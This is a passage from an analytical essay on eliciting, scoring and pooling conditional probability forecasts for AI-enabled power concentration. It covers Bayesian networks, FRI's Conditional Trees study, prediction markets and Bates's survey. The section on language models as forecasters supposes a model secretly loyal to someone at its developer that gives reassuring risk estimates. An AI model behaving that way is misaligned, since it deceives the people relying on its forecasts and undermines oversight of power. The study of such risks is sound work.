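The order of the first step follows Wilkerson and Smith, who argue that people are usually much surer of their beliefs about structure than of their numbers. Each missing arrow in a network represents an assumption of conditional independence, which Wilkerson and Smith turn into a plain question. In their food assistance example, one question is whether knowing a neighbourhood's income gives any further information about the benefits it receives. This might remind the experts that income determines who is eligible, in which case the diagram needs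 another arrow. For the common-cause network, a facilitator could ask, "If you already knew how fast AI research was being automated, would news of a large lead change your probability of exclusive access?" If a forecaster says yes, their network needs an arrow between L and X.

Wilkerson and Smith also warn that experts tend to list the quantities they usually measure and overlook the forces behind them. A group of AI forecasters might list benchmark scores and computing budgets but leave out a president's control over the security services.

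For the second step, "large lead" could mean that on 1 January 2031 no rival has a system as capable as the leader's best system of 12 months earlier. "Exclusive access" could mean that fewer than 50 people can use the leader's strongest system on that date. The failure of outside checks is much harder to define, and any definition that can be checked against a court record or an audit will cover only part of it. All three events should refer to the same date. Otherwise, one forecaster may consider access during the lead and another access years later.

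The fourth step includes an extra question to check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. P(X | not L) can be calculated from P(L), P(X) and P(X | L), so if the forecaster gives a different value, the estimates are inconsistent.

### Repairing an incoherent set of answers

Suppose the facilitator also asks for the reverse conditional, P(L | X), and a forecaster gives the answers in the first column of figures below. All the numbers are illustrative.

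| Probability | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| L | 20% | 20% |
| X | 20% | 20% |
| X, given L | 60% | 50% |
| X, given no L | 15% | 12.5% |
| L, given X | 40% | 50% |

Out of 100 worlds, 20 have a large lead, and 60% of those, or 12, have exclusive access. Of the other 80 worlds, 15%, or 12, also have exclusive access. That makes 24 worlds with exclusive access, but the forecaster said 20.

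Asking the reverse question reveals a second conflict. If 40% of the 20 worlds with exclusive access have a large lead, only 8 worlds have both, not 12.

The arithmetic doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the facilitator lays out the counts and asks which number the forecaster trusts least. The forecaster reached 60% by imagining a secretive company, but on reflection decides that some leads would belong to government consortia with thousands of users. That lowers P(X | L) to 50%, so 10 worlds have both factors. The forecaster is fairly confident of the 20% for exclusive access, so the other 10 of those 20 worlds must be among the 80 without a large lead, which makes P(X | not L) 12.5%. P(L | X) must then be 10 out of 20, or 50%. The forecaster considers whether half of all cases of exclusive access would come with a large lead, and accepts that figure.

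The scenario tree uses the revised answers. Another forecaster might have kept both original conditional probabilities and raised P(X) to 24%, which would be just as coherent. The joint probability of L and X would then be 12%.

Software could instead find the nearest coherent set of numbers. Werner and colleagues point out that forecasters' confidence in the final assessment depends on whether they agree with the adjustment. Telling forecasters the permitted range in advance also prevents incoherence. With these marginals, P(X | not L) cannot exceed 25%, because even if every case of exclusive access arose without a lead, there would be only 20 such cases in the 80 worlds without a lead. But Werner and colleagues warn that limits like this can make the questions much less intuitive.

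To add the third factor, the forecaster must give a probability of failed checks for each combination of L and X. Out of 100 worlds, 10 have both factors, 10 have only L, 10 have only X and 70 have neither. If the forecaster says 60% with both factors, 30% with either one and 20% with neither, checks fail in 6 + 3 + 3 + 14 = 26 worlds, but the forecaster's original marginal was 20%. If that 20% described a world with neither factor, the marginal should rise to 26%. If it was an average over all worlds, the probability with neither factor has to fall to 11.4%, as in the tree.

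A forecast can pass the check and still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who answers 20% to every question about L and X is coherent, but has assumed without noticing that L and X are independent.

### The IDEA protocol

When several experts take part, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a modified form of Delphi, an older method in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's.

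First, each expert studies the question and answers privately, so that nobody anchors on the most senior person. The facilitator then shows everyone the range of answers, and the group discusses the reasons and evidence for them. Next, each expert gives a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others. Finally, the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, using methods compared in a later section. Murray and colleagues collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity in their risk models.

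Discussion between rounds is especially useful for conditional questions because experts may picture different situations when given the same condition. One might assume that a company hiding from regulators holds the large lead, and put the probability of exclusive access at 80%. Another might assume that a public programme with many contractors holds it, and answer 20%. Averaging their first-round answers would hide this disagreement about who is likely to hold the lead. After the discussion, the group could split the question into one for each case, or each expert could weigh both cases before answering again.

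The interval between the two private rounds is also the best time for the coherence check. Each expert can see the joint probabilities their answers imply before the discussion and correct those answers afterward. If the facilitator averages incoherent answers first, it becomes harder to trace the conflicts to anyone's reasoning.

### Conditional medians for continuous quantities

Vine copulas need different questions. Hosack asks experts about only one quantity at a time, because people typically judge joint probabilities poorly. Once the questions become conditional, Hosack asks only for medians, because conditional ranges are harder to judge. Each question keeps the earlier conditions when it adds a new one, so experts never have to forget an assumption they have just been told to make.

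A simplified version of the idea works for the pace of growth, the lead and the concentration of access, if we assume every term in the vine is Gaussian. The forecaster's median lead is about 5 months. The facilitator says, "Suppose growth is four times the recent pace. What is your median lead now?" The forecaster says 8 months. Growth at four times the recent pace is at the 80th percentile of the forecaster's distribution for pace, which corresponds to a normal score of 0.84. A lead of 8 months is at the 66th percentile of the forecaster's original distribution for lead, which corresponds to a score of 0.41. The correlation between pace and lead is therefore 0.41/0.84, or about 0.49.

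Suppose the same news about growth moves the forecaster's median for the concentration of access to its 66th percentile too, which gives a correlation of 0.49. The facilitator then keeps the pace at four and adds that the lead is 12 months, and the forecaster raises the median for access to the 75th percentile.

A 12-month lead is at the 80th percentile overall, but only at the 69th among worlds with such fast growth, because the forecaster already expected a longer lead there. The last term in the vine, the correlation between lead and access given the pace, is

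r = (0.67 − 0.41) / (0.87 × 0.50) ≈ 0.6

Here, 0.67, 0.41 and 0.50 are the normal scores of the 75th, 66th and 69th percentiles, and 0.87 is √(1 − 0.49²).

If the forecaster had kept the median for access at the 66th percentile after hearing about the lead, r would be zero and the modeller could drop the term. Hosack's method allows the modeller to drop terms in this way when further conditions no longer change the expert's answers or when time runs out.

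### Language models as forecasters

Few people know enough about both AI and the risk in question to answer these questions well, so Murray and colleagues explore using large language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. They describe the approach as nascent, but it could remove the practical limit on how many questions a modeler can ask. For example, the 225 extra questions about pairs of quantities in the ransomware model would exhaust a human panel, but a language model could answer them in minutes.

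Similarity to human answers is a limited test of a conditional forecast. A model could match the experts' average on every marginal and still give conditional probabilities that contradict them. It could also match the experts' conditional probabilities because both update too little.

Coherence is easier to test in a language model than in a person, because a model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, without seeing its earlier replies. If it gives P(L), P(X), P(X | L) and P(X | not L) separately, the law of total probability, used in the worked repair, shows whether the four are consistent. Rewording the questions shows how stable each answer is. Asking all four questions in one conversation is a weaker test, because a capable model can do the arithmetic and adjust one number to make the total right. The answers would then be coherent, but that would not show that the model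 had better grounds for its 50%.

Language models can learn from published forecasts, including Carlsmith's, so a model that produces a similar figure may be repeating a published one rather than confirming it. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. If modelers accept a language model because it agrees with a human panel, they cannot then count its answers as independent support for the panel.

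When an AI model forecasts power concentration, its developer may be one of the groups whose power is in question. This is much less of a problem for forecasts of ransomware damage. If the model were secretly loyal to someone at the developer, it could give reassuring estimates of the risk that person poses. Comparing models from competing developers would offer some protection, but less if one developer were far ahead and its rivals' models could not follow the same arguments.

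These problems matter less when people can check what a language model contributes. It can list ways that exclusive access might arise without a large lead, point out that two experts read a condition differently, or find conflicting answers in a long questionnaire. The probability that outside checks fail is much harder to verify, and modelers should report a language model's figure separately from the human estimates so that readers can see how much the result depends on it.

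## Which conditional questions to ask and how to score them

Ten yes-or-no factors form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in total, 1,013 combinations of two or more. No panel can answer a question about each, and most of the answers would barely change the final estimate. Forecasters need fewer judgments if they first estimate how much knowing each factor alone would change the probability of the outcome. For ten factors this takes 21 judgments: the probability of the outcome, the probability of each factor, and the probability of the outcome given each factor. Forecasters then consider every combination of only the three or four most informative factors.

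### How much information a question gives

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The expected information that a question c gives about a final outcome U is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U | c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))

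VOI stands for value of information. Suppose c is a large lead (L) in the illustrative scenario tree, where power concentration has a 6% probability and an entropy of 0.327 bits. If L happens, which has a 20% probability, the probability of power concentration rises to 6% / 20% = 30%, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. If L does not happen, power concentration is impossible in this model and the entropy is zero. The average entropy after learning the answer is 20% × 0.881 = 0.176 bits, so the question's VOI is 0.151 bits, or 46% of the original uncertainty. Learning that L happened would leave the forecaster less certain, since 30% is closer to 50% than 6% is, but the average entropy still falls.

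Exclusive access (X) and failed checks (C) also score 46%, because all three factors have the same marginal probability and the outcome requires all of them. Learning about both L and X removes 70% of the uncertainty, less than the 92% sum of their scores, because each partly predicts the other. The second question should therefore be the one that removes the most remaining uncertainty once the first is answered. Scoring factors one at a time can also miss a factor that matters only in combination with others, such as one that raises the risk after a large lead and lowers it otherwise.

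### The conditional-trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the main test of this approach. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Extinction is a different outcome from power concentration, but it is just as distant and unprecedented.

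FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best event, described it in more detail, and repeated the exercise for later dates. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. It turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions but did not finalize the wording of some.

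Eight superforecasters narrowed the list by judging each question in about a minute, and FRI staff and collaborators stood in for the experts at this stage. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered random subsets, so each question had only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. Someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove, so McCaslin and colleagues divided each person's VOI by that person's initial entropy. The 46% above was calculated this way. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each of several questions would remove.

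| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
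| By 2070, no aligned general AI exists | 0.37% | 14.71% |

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The best platform question scored 0.28% with the superforecasters, and nine of the 13 interview questions the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, since nobody chose the platform questions for how informative they are about extinction.

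Among the 2030 questions, both groups ranked the one about people losing access to money or elections first. It is also the question closest to power concentration. Superforecasters expected its answer to remove 3.55% of their uncertainty on average, but one person accounts for most of that figure. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so the answer would remove 25% of their uncertainty. The other seven average about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

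Seven superforecasters then considered all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions, estimating the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction given that combination. If all four events happened, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. A panel on power concentration could do the same with its own four best indicators.

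McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The samples were tiny, and nearly all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were not, so the study cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. Forecasters often gave incoherent conditional probabilities at first. The initial screening also worked badly for the experts, since a question chosen at random from the bottom half of the rankings came second among their 2030 questions. The most important limitation is that the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they would, or whether the change would make them more accurate. FRI suggests surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

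### Expert panels since 2024

FRI's largest later project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The forecasts in the paper's summary are all marginal. Experts forecast either the probability of an event or a quantity, such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist by 2030, for which they give a median and often the 25th and 75th percentiles.

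Researchers can't recover the missing conditional probabilities by correlating the panel's answers. Experts who expect fast progress may also expect high investment, but that pattern reflects differences between experts and doesn't show how any one expert's forecast of investment would change on learning that progress was fast.

The panel could add conditional questions with fairly little extra work, because it already forecasts events that could serve as conditions. The average expert gave a 23% probability that, in 2030, the panel will judge progress to have been "rapid". The same experts could estimate the probability of exclusive access if that happens and if it does not. A later round, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI's effect on AI research and on technology companies. Both topics are relevant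 to whether one project could gain a large lead.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to forecast the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) extinction question and four of the indicators as conditional pairs. FRI also lists conditional policy forecasts among its projects.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition may never happen

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

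We can score a forecast of P(X | L) only if L happens. A proper scoring rule stays proper under this restriction, because cancelling the score when L doesn't happen doesn't change which forecast is best when it does. But the expected reward for careful thought shrinks with the probability of L, and evidence about forecasters' skill builds up slowly. Suppose the right answer to each of a set of independent conditional questions is 50%, and a rival forecaster always says 35%. The rival's Brier score is worse by only 0.0225 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. It takes about 180 scored questions for the average gap to reach two standard errors. If each condition has a 20% chance of happening, that requires asking about 900 questions.

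Conditional questions are easier to score when their conditions are near-term and neither rare nor nearly certain. A yes-or-no question gives at most as much information as its entropy, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% but only 0.29 bits at 5% or 95%. Such conditions are less relevant, though, because a forecaster who is good at predicting the effects of small leads may be bad at predicting the effects of enormous ones.

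Asking for both P(X | L) and P(X | not L) guarantees that one of the two forecasts gets a score. A single case can't test the gap between them, because only one branch happens. But over many pairs, researchers can check whether forecasters who predict large gaps do better than those who predict small ones.

Forecasters can also give a probability for each of the four combinations, and one of these always happens. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, then splits into two parts:

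ln P(L and X) = ln P(L) + ln P(X | L)

The next table compares a forecaster who uses the probabilities in the illustrative tree with one who assumes independence. A positive difference favours the tree.

| Result | Tree | Independence | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and X | 10% | 4% | +0.92 |
| L only | 10% | 16% | −0.47 |
| X only | 10% | 16% | −0.47 |
| Neither | 70% | 64% | +0.09 |

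If neither happens, the tree scores slightly better than independence because it gave X a 12.5% probability without a lead, while independence gave it 20%. This tests P(X | L) only indirectly. With the marginals fixed at 20%, a forecaster who raises P(X | L) must lower P(X | not L), which is the number scored here. If the marginals were free to vary, two forecasters could give the same P(X | not L) but quite different values of P(X | L), and they would get the same score.

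A question about power concentration may not resolve for decades, and by then there may be no one in a position to settle it honestly. One proposal is a self-resolving market, which pays participants based on other participants' forecasts rather than on what happens. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets reward truthful answers only if participants share a common prior, meaning that all their disagreements come from different information. That assumption is implausible for groups whose probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 67.

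### Conditional prediction markets

A market can elicit conditional probabilities by cancelling trades when the condition isn't met. Suppose someone pays 50 cents for a contract on exclusive access (X), conditional on a large lead (L). If there is a large lead, the contract pays $1 if exclusive access occurs and nothing otherwise. If there is no large lead, the market cancels the trade and refunds the 50 cents. The price should therefore settle near traders' estimate of P(X | L).

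The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to make decisions, a system called futarchy. The blogger Dynomight objects, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, that these prices show what a decision would be evidence of, not what it would cause. Tesla's share price might be lower in a market conditional on the board firing Elon Musk, even if replacing Musk would help the company, because a firing would suggest that the chair wanted to ruin Musk and might damage Tesla in other ways. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had earlier made the same point using a common cause that affects both an election and the risk of nuclear war. A market on the audit law in the section on Bayesian networks would be misleading for the same reason. A contract on failed checks would trade at about 18 cents with the law and 15 cents without it, although the law halves the probability of failed checks.

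Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price will be flipped, and trades on the other will be voided. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, but if they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

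Hanson replies in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that traders, unlike simple statistical models, can use everything they know about causes, and that those who use the wrong kind of probability will lose money to those who use the right one. Hanson accepts that prices can mislead when decision-makers know something traders do not, and proposes announcing clearly when the decision will happen and letting insiders trade beforehand, so that prices already reflect what they know. A commenter on Dynomight's post offers a narrower defence. Traders can safely overpay for an option only while it is unlikely to win, so the best option might still end up with the highest price even if the other prices are wrong.

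Hanson's remedy seems weakest for power concentration, because the best-informed insiders could be the people planning to seize power, and they would have good reason not to reveal their plans through trades. Even if the commenter's defence is correct, it applies only to choosing the best option, not to the probabilities that forecasters need for a model.

Randomising some decisions is a more reliable fix. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best price can give traders a reason to misreport their beliefs, and describes rules that give every option some chance of being chosen. When chance alone picks the option, the choice is no longer evidence of anything else. A regulator could choose at random which companies get a surprise audit, but no government will decide at random whether to merge its country's AI projects.

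Dynomight's objection matters much less for filling in a scenario tree, because the tree needs the observational probability that an ordinary conditional market estimates. Voided trades still tie up money without earning a return. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) suggests trading on the combinations of decision and outcome instead. Exactly one of the four contracts on L and X would pay out, so no trades would be voided. Dividing the price of "L and X" by the combined price of "L and X" and "L and not X" gives P(X | L).

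### Three question pairs on power concentration

Each pair below has a condition that will resolve by mid-2027 and an outcome that will resolve by the end of that year. Forecasters give the probability of the condition, then the probability of the outcome if the condition holds and if it does not.

| Pair | Condition | Outcome by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each publicly named an external safety auditor. | An external auditor of at least one of them has published a statement that it tested the company's most capable model, including unreleased ones. |
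| Early access | Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, a US agency or an AI company confirms that the agency used a new model before its public release. | A US agency has used a model for at least 90 days while no customer outside government could. |
| Lead | On 30 June 2027, one company's best model can complete tasks at least twice as long as any rival's, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. | The company that was ahead on 30 June has confirmed that it kept a model stronger than its best public one in internal use for at least 90 days. |

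The auditor pair concerns outside checks. The six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, as of 6 December, the pledges were voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Companies could hire auditors privately, so the condition requires that the auditor be publicly named. The outcome is about access because an auditor who never sees the strongest systems is a weak check. If the companies seem almost certain to meet the deadline, a better condition would be that all six confirm a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, which they have only said they will aim for.

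Suppose a forecaster gives the auditor condition a 60% probability, and gives the outcome a 30% probability if the condition holds and 15% if it does not. The probabilities are then 18% that both occur, 42% that only the condition does, 6% that only the outcome does, and 34% that neither does. These can be scored with a logarithmic rule. Companies that meet the deadline may have been more open to begin with, so the gap between 30% and 15% cannot be read as the effect of naming auditors.

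The early-access pair concerns exclusive access by a government. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but that the agencies cannot block a release. The outcome requires 90 days because a short review before release is not in itself exclusive access. Much of the government's use could be secret, in which case a "no" would mean only that nobody had confirmed it. The question should therefore name the officials and company statements that count as confirmation.

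The lead pair is the closest to P(X | L) and P(X | not L) in the three-factor example. Twice a rival's task length is a far smaller lead than the one in the example, but it could plausibly happen by June 2027. The question should be void if METR has not published results for at least three companies by then, since a lead over untested rivals would mean little. Forecasters should also say how each condition would change their probability of AI-enabled power concentration, so that the VOI formula can show which of the three pairs is worth repeating.

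## Combining forecasters who disagree

When we combine probabilities from several forecasters, the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a 90% probability and another gives each of them 10%. Both think the events are independent, so the first puts the probability of both happening at 81% and the second puts it at 1%. The average of these joint probabilities is 41%. But if we average the marginal probabilities first, each event gets 50%, and multiplying gives 25%.

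Both forecasters treat the events as independent, but the 41% joint probability implies strong dependence. Dividing it by the 50% marginal gives an 82% probability of the second event given the first.

### The covariance identity

Pick one of the forecasters at random, and let P and Q be the probabilities this person gives to the two events. The covariance of P and Q measures whether people who are above average on one are also above average on the other:

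Cov(P, Q) = E[(P − E[P]) × (Q − E[Q])]

E stands for the average over forecasters. Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[PQ] − E[P]E[Q], so

E[PQ] = E[P]E[Q] + Cov(P, Q)

In the example, one forecaster is 40 percentage points above the average on both events and the other is 40 points below on both. The covariance is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which is the gap between 25% and 41%.

Asking good conditional questions does not remove this gap, because Q can also be the probability of the second event given the first. Suppose an optimist gives the three steps on the path to L, X and C probabilities of 10%, 25% and 40%, while a pessimist gives 30%, 75% and 80%. The averages are 20%, 50% and 60%, as in the scenario tree, and their product is 6%. But the optimist's product is 1% and the pessimist's is 18%, which average 9.5%.

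Pooling can also hide dependence that every forecaster sees. Suppose one forecaster gives L 30% and X 10%, while another gives L 10% and X 30%. Both think a large lead makes exclusive access a third more likely than it is overall, so both put the joint probability at 4%. After averaging, L and X both have marginals of 20% and the joint probability is still 4%, as if they were independent. The negative covariance between the forecasters' marginals cancels the positive dependence in each forecaster's answers.

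### Dependent events and correlated uncertainty

Either of the two kinds of dependence described earlier can push a joint probability above the product of the marginals. The first is dependence between the events themselves, and the second is correlated uncertainty about their probabilities, where errors in the estimates are dependent.

For someone placing a bet, uncertainty about which of the original two forecasters is right links the two events, as rapid automation did in the common-cause network. A person who cannot tell which forecaster is right should give 41% to both events happening. If the first event then happens, the forecaster who said 90% is 90% likely to be right, and the probability of the second event rises to 82%. But this link does not make one event a cause of the other. If a government deliberately brought about the first event, the probability of the second would stay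 at 50%.

Correlated uncertainty changes the final probability only if the outcome combines at least two uncertain probabilities. For a single event, someone who is sure of 50% and someone torn equally between 10% and 90% should accept the same bets. Even with two probabilities, the covariance is zero if their errors are unrelated or we know one probability exactly.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Bates tried to account for this kind of uncertainty. The essay was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence, they answered six questions, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, about a catastrophe caused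 by an out-of-control AI system.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. Each simulation drew one answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied them, so a single simulated forecast could combine the views of six people. Just over half of the results were below 3%. To get the headline estimate of 1.6%, Bates converted the results to odds, took their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product) and converted it back to a probability. Bates had to approximate the mean because the computer could not take the 5,000th root.

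Readers asked what would happen if each person's answers stayed together, and Bates worked it out.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each forecaster's answers together, rather than mixing them at random, nearly doubles the mean. Random mixing removes any covariance between questions, so the mean of the simulations should equal the product of the six average answers. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* predicted this, and Bates found the product was 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulations.

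The geometric mean hides most of the difference. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on which answers are grouped together. If everyone had answered every question, the geometric mean of the probabilities would have been practically the same in both rows. The 1.6% and 2.3% can differ because Bates used odds instead of probabilities, which gives more weight to very high risks, and because some answers were missing.

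Missing answers may also explain part of the gap between the two ordinary means, 9.6% and 17.3%, so the gap is an imperfect measure of how much correlation matters. The simulations draw only on answers people gave. But if someone skipped a question and the calculation multiplied their remaining answers, it treated the skipped step as certain and overstated that person's risk.

### The dispute over the 1.6%

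Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In reply to critics, Bates argued that the answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but that most of the correlation involved the question about how hard alignment is. Merging steps to form a four-step model had also left the geometric mean largely unchanged. Bates estimated that correlation might have lowered the result by about half, and considered this tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

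That defence is weaker than it looks, because six questions form 15 pairs and even modest correlations between them can add up. Very low answers also clustered among a few people. By Bates's count, five people gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If those 19 answers had been scattered at random, we would expect about 0.3 people to have given three or more, but three people did.

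One critic imagined someone who gives all six steps 10% and someone else who gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing each step's answer at random from the two gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters agree with the pessimist at some steps and the optimist at others. The critic also pointed out that if the pessimist turned out to be wrong about the first step, we should trust that person less about the rest, but random mixing discards that information.

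Other objections concerned the geometric mean. Bates reported a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Such worlds alone add at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is already more than the 1.6% estimate. Another commenter described a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone relying on it would turn the bet down.

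Some commenters still defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for pooling the opinions of similarly informed people. One suggested using it to pool opinions about each input, then taking an ordinary mean over the remaining uncertainty. A few extreme answers strongly influenced Bates's headline figure. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates removed the lowest answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

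When Bates asked respondents directly for the probability of catastrophe, their estimates were higher still. The geometric mean of the odds was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying each person's own steps. Some respondents may have considered routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or may not have fully accounted for the earlier steps when answering the later ones. Mixing answers across people cannot explain this gap, because neither figure involves it.

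Bates cared more about the spread of results than about any average, and argued that we probably live in a low-risk world. Bates compared this to a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, averaged over two possibilities: the chance is 50% if a careless electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out which is true before deciding what to do. The spread also makes repeated fires more likely. If fires in different years are independent once we know who did the wiring, the chance of a fire in both of the next two years is 4.6%, rather than the 1% found by multiplying 10% by 10%.

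The survey did not measure how uncertain each person was about the chance. Someone who is certain that the chance is 50% and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%. The simulated distribution therefore mostly reflects disagreement between people rather than the range of worlds we might be living in.

### Real structure or general pessimism?

Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why the answers are correlated. Suppose the more worried respondents expect AI to improve suddenly. A sudden improvement would make alignment harder and leave less time to contain a system that misbehaves, so a respondent's high answers to both questions belong together. Mixing them with other people's answers creates hypothetical forecasters who expect a sudden jump at one step and slow progress at the next. In that case, 17.3% is the better summary of the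 survey, apart from the missing answers.

Alternatively, some people may give high probabilities to anything alarming, while others give low ones to anything that sounds like science fiction. Suppose that in the two-forecaster example, an unbiased forecaster would consider the events independent and give each 50%, and that temperament alone moved the two forecasters to 90% and 10%. The right joint probability is then 25%. Averaging the forecasters' joint probabilities gives 41%, because each forecaster's bias shifts both events in the same direction, which the average treats as dependence between the events.

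Bates's survey cannot separate these explanations, and both are probably partly true. A panel could investigate by asking for reasons as well as numbers, and by including questions about unrelated dangers, such as floods or bank failures. If the people who give high answers about AI also give high answers about floods, a general tendency probably explains some of the correlation. If their answers differ only on questions linked by a shared argument about AI, the case for keeping those answers together is stronger. Until someone has done this, the most honest course is to report both results.

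### Comparing the pooling methods

The next table applies four methods to the original two forecasters.

| Method | Both events happen | Second event, given the first |
|---|---|---|
| Sample one forecaster at a time | 41% | 82% |
| Average the joint distributions | 41% | 82% |
| Average the probabilities within an agreed network | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 25% | 50% |

Murray and colleagues use the first method, with every expert equally likely to be picked. This method keeps both the real structure in an expert's answers and any general optimism or pessimism. When they use language models to simulate five cybersecurity experts, they instead take a simple average of the five answers to each question. Feeding those averages into a risk model would lose the covariance.

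Averaging the joint distributions, known as linear pooling, gives the same probabilities without simulation. Its main drawback is that it can make events dependent even when every forecaster considers them independent. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which one person assigns two events 50% each and another assigns them 80% and 60%, both believing them independent. The average probability that both events occur is 36.5%, but the averaged marginals of 65% and 55% multiply to 35.75%, so a Bayesian network of the pooled beliefs would need an arrow between the events, which neither person's own network would have.

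This is reasonable if the pool represents someone who does not know whom to trust. The modeller can show where the dependence comes from by adding a node for whose estimates are right, with arrows to both events. The events remain independent within each state of that node. Without the node, a reader might mistake disagreement between forecasters for a causal link between, say, a large lead and exclusive access.

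A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each combination of events, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In Pennock and Wellman's example, it gives a joint probability of 36.7% and keeps the events independent. It would also preserve a common-cause network in which rapid automation has arrows to L, X and C. But if the forecasters all agree that two independent causes share an effect, the pool generally makes the causes dependent. Pennock and Wellman prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no pooling method can preserve every network structure that the forecasters agree on.

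The methods also respond differently to new evidence. If the first event happens, both forecasters keep their original probabilities for the second, so averaging their opinions again gives 50%. Updating the linear pool itself gives 82%, because it shifts weight towards the forecaster who thought the first event more likely. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this mismatch among the standard objections to linear pooling. It also notes that a linear pool of incoherent answers is usually incoherent, whereas geometric pooling always produces coherent results. Coherent results can still rest on incoherent answers, which is another reason to check each person's answers before pooling.

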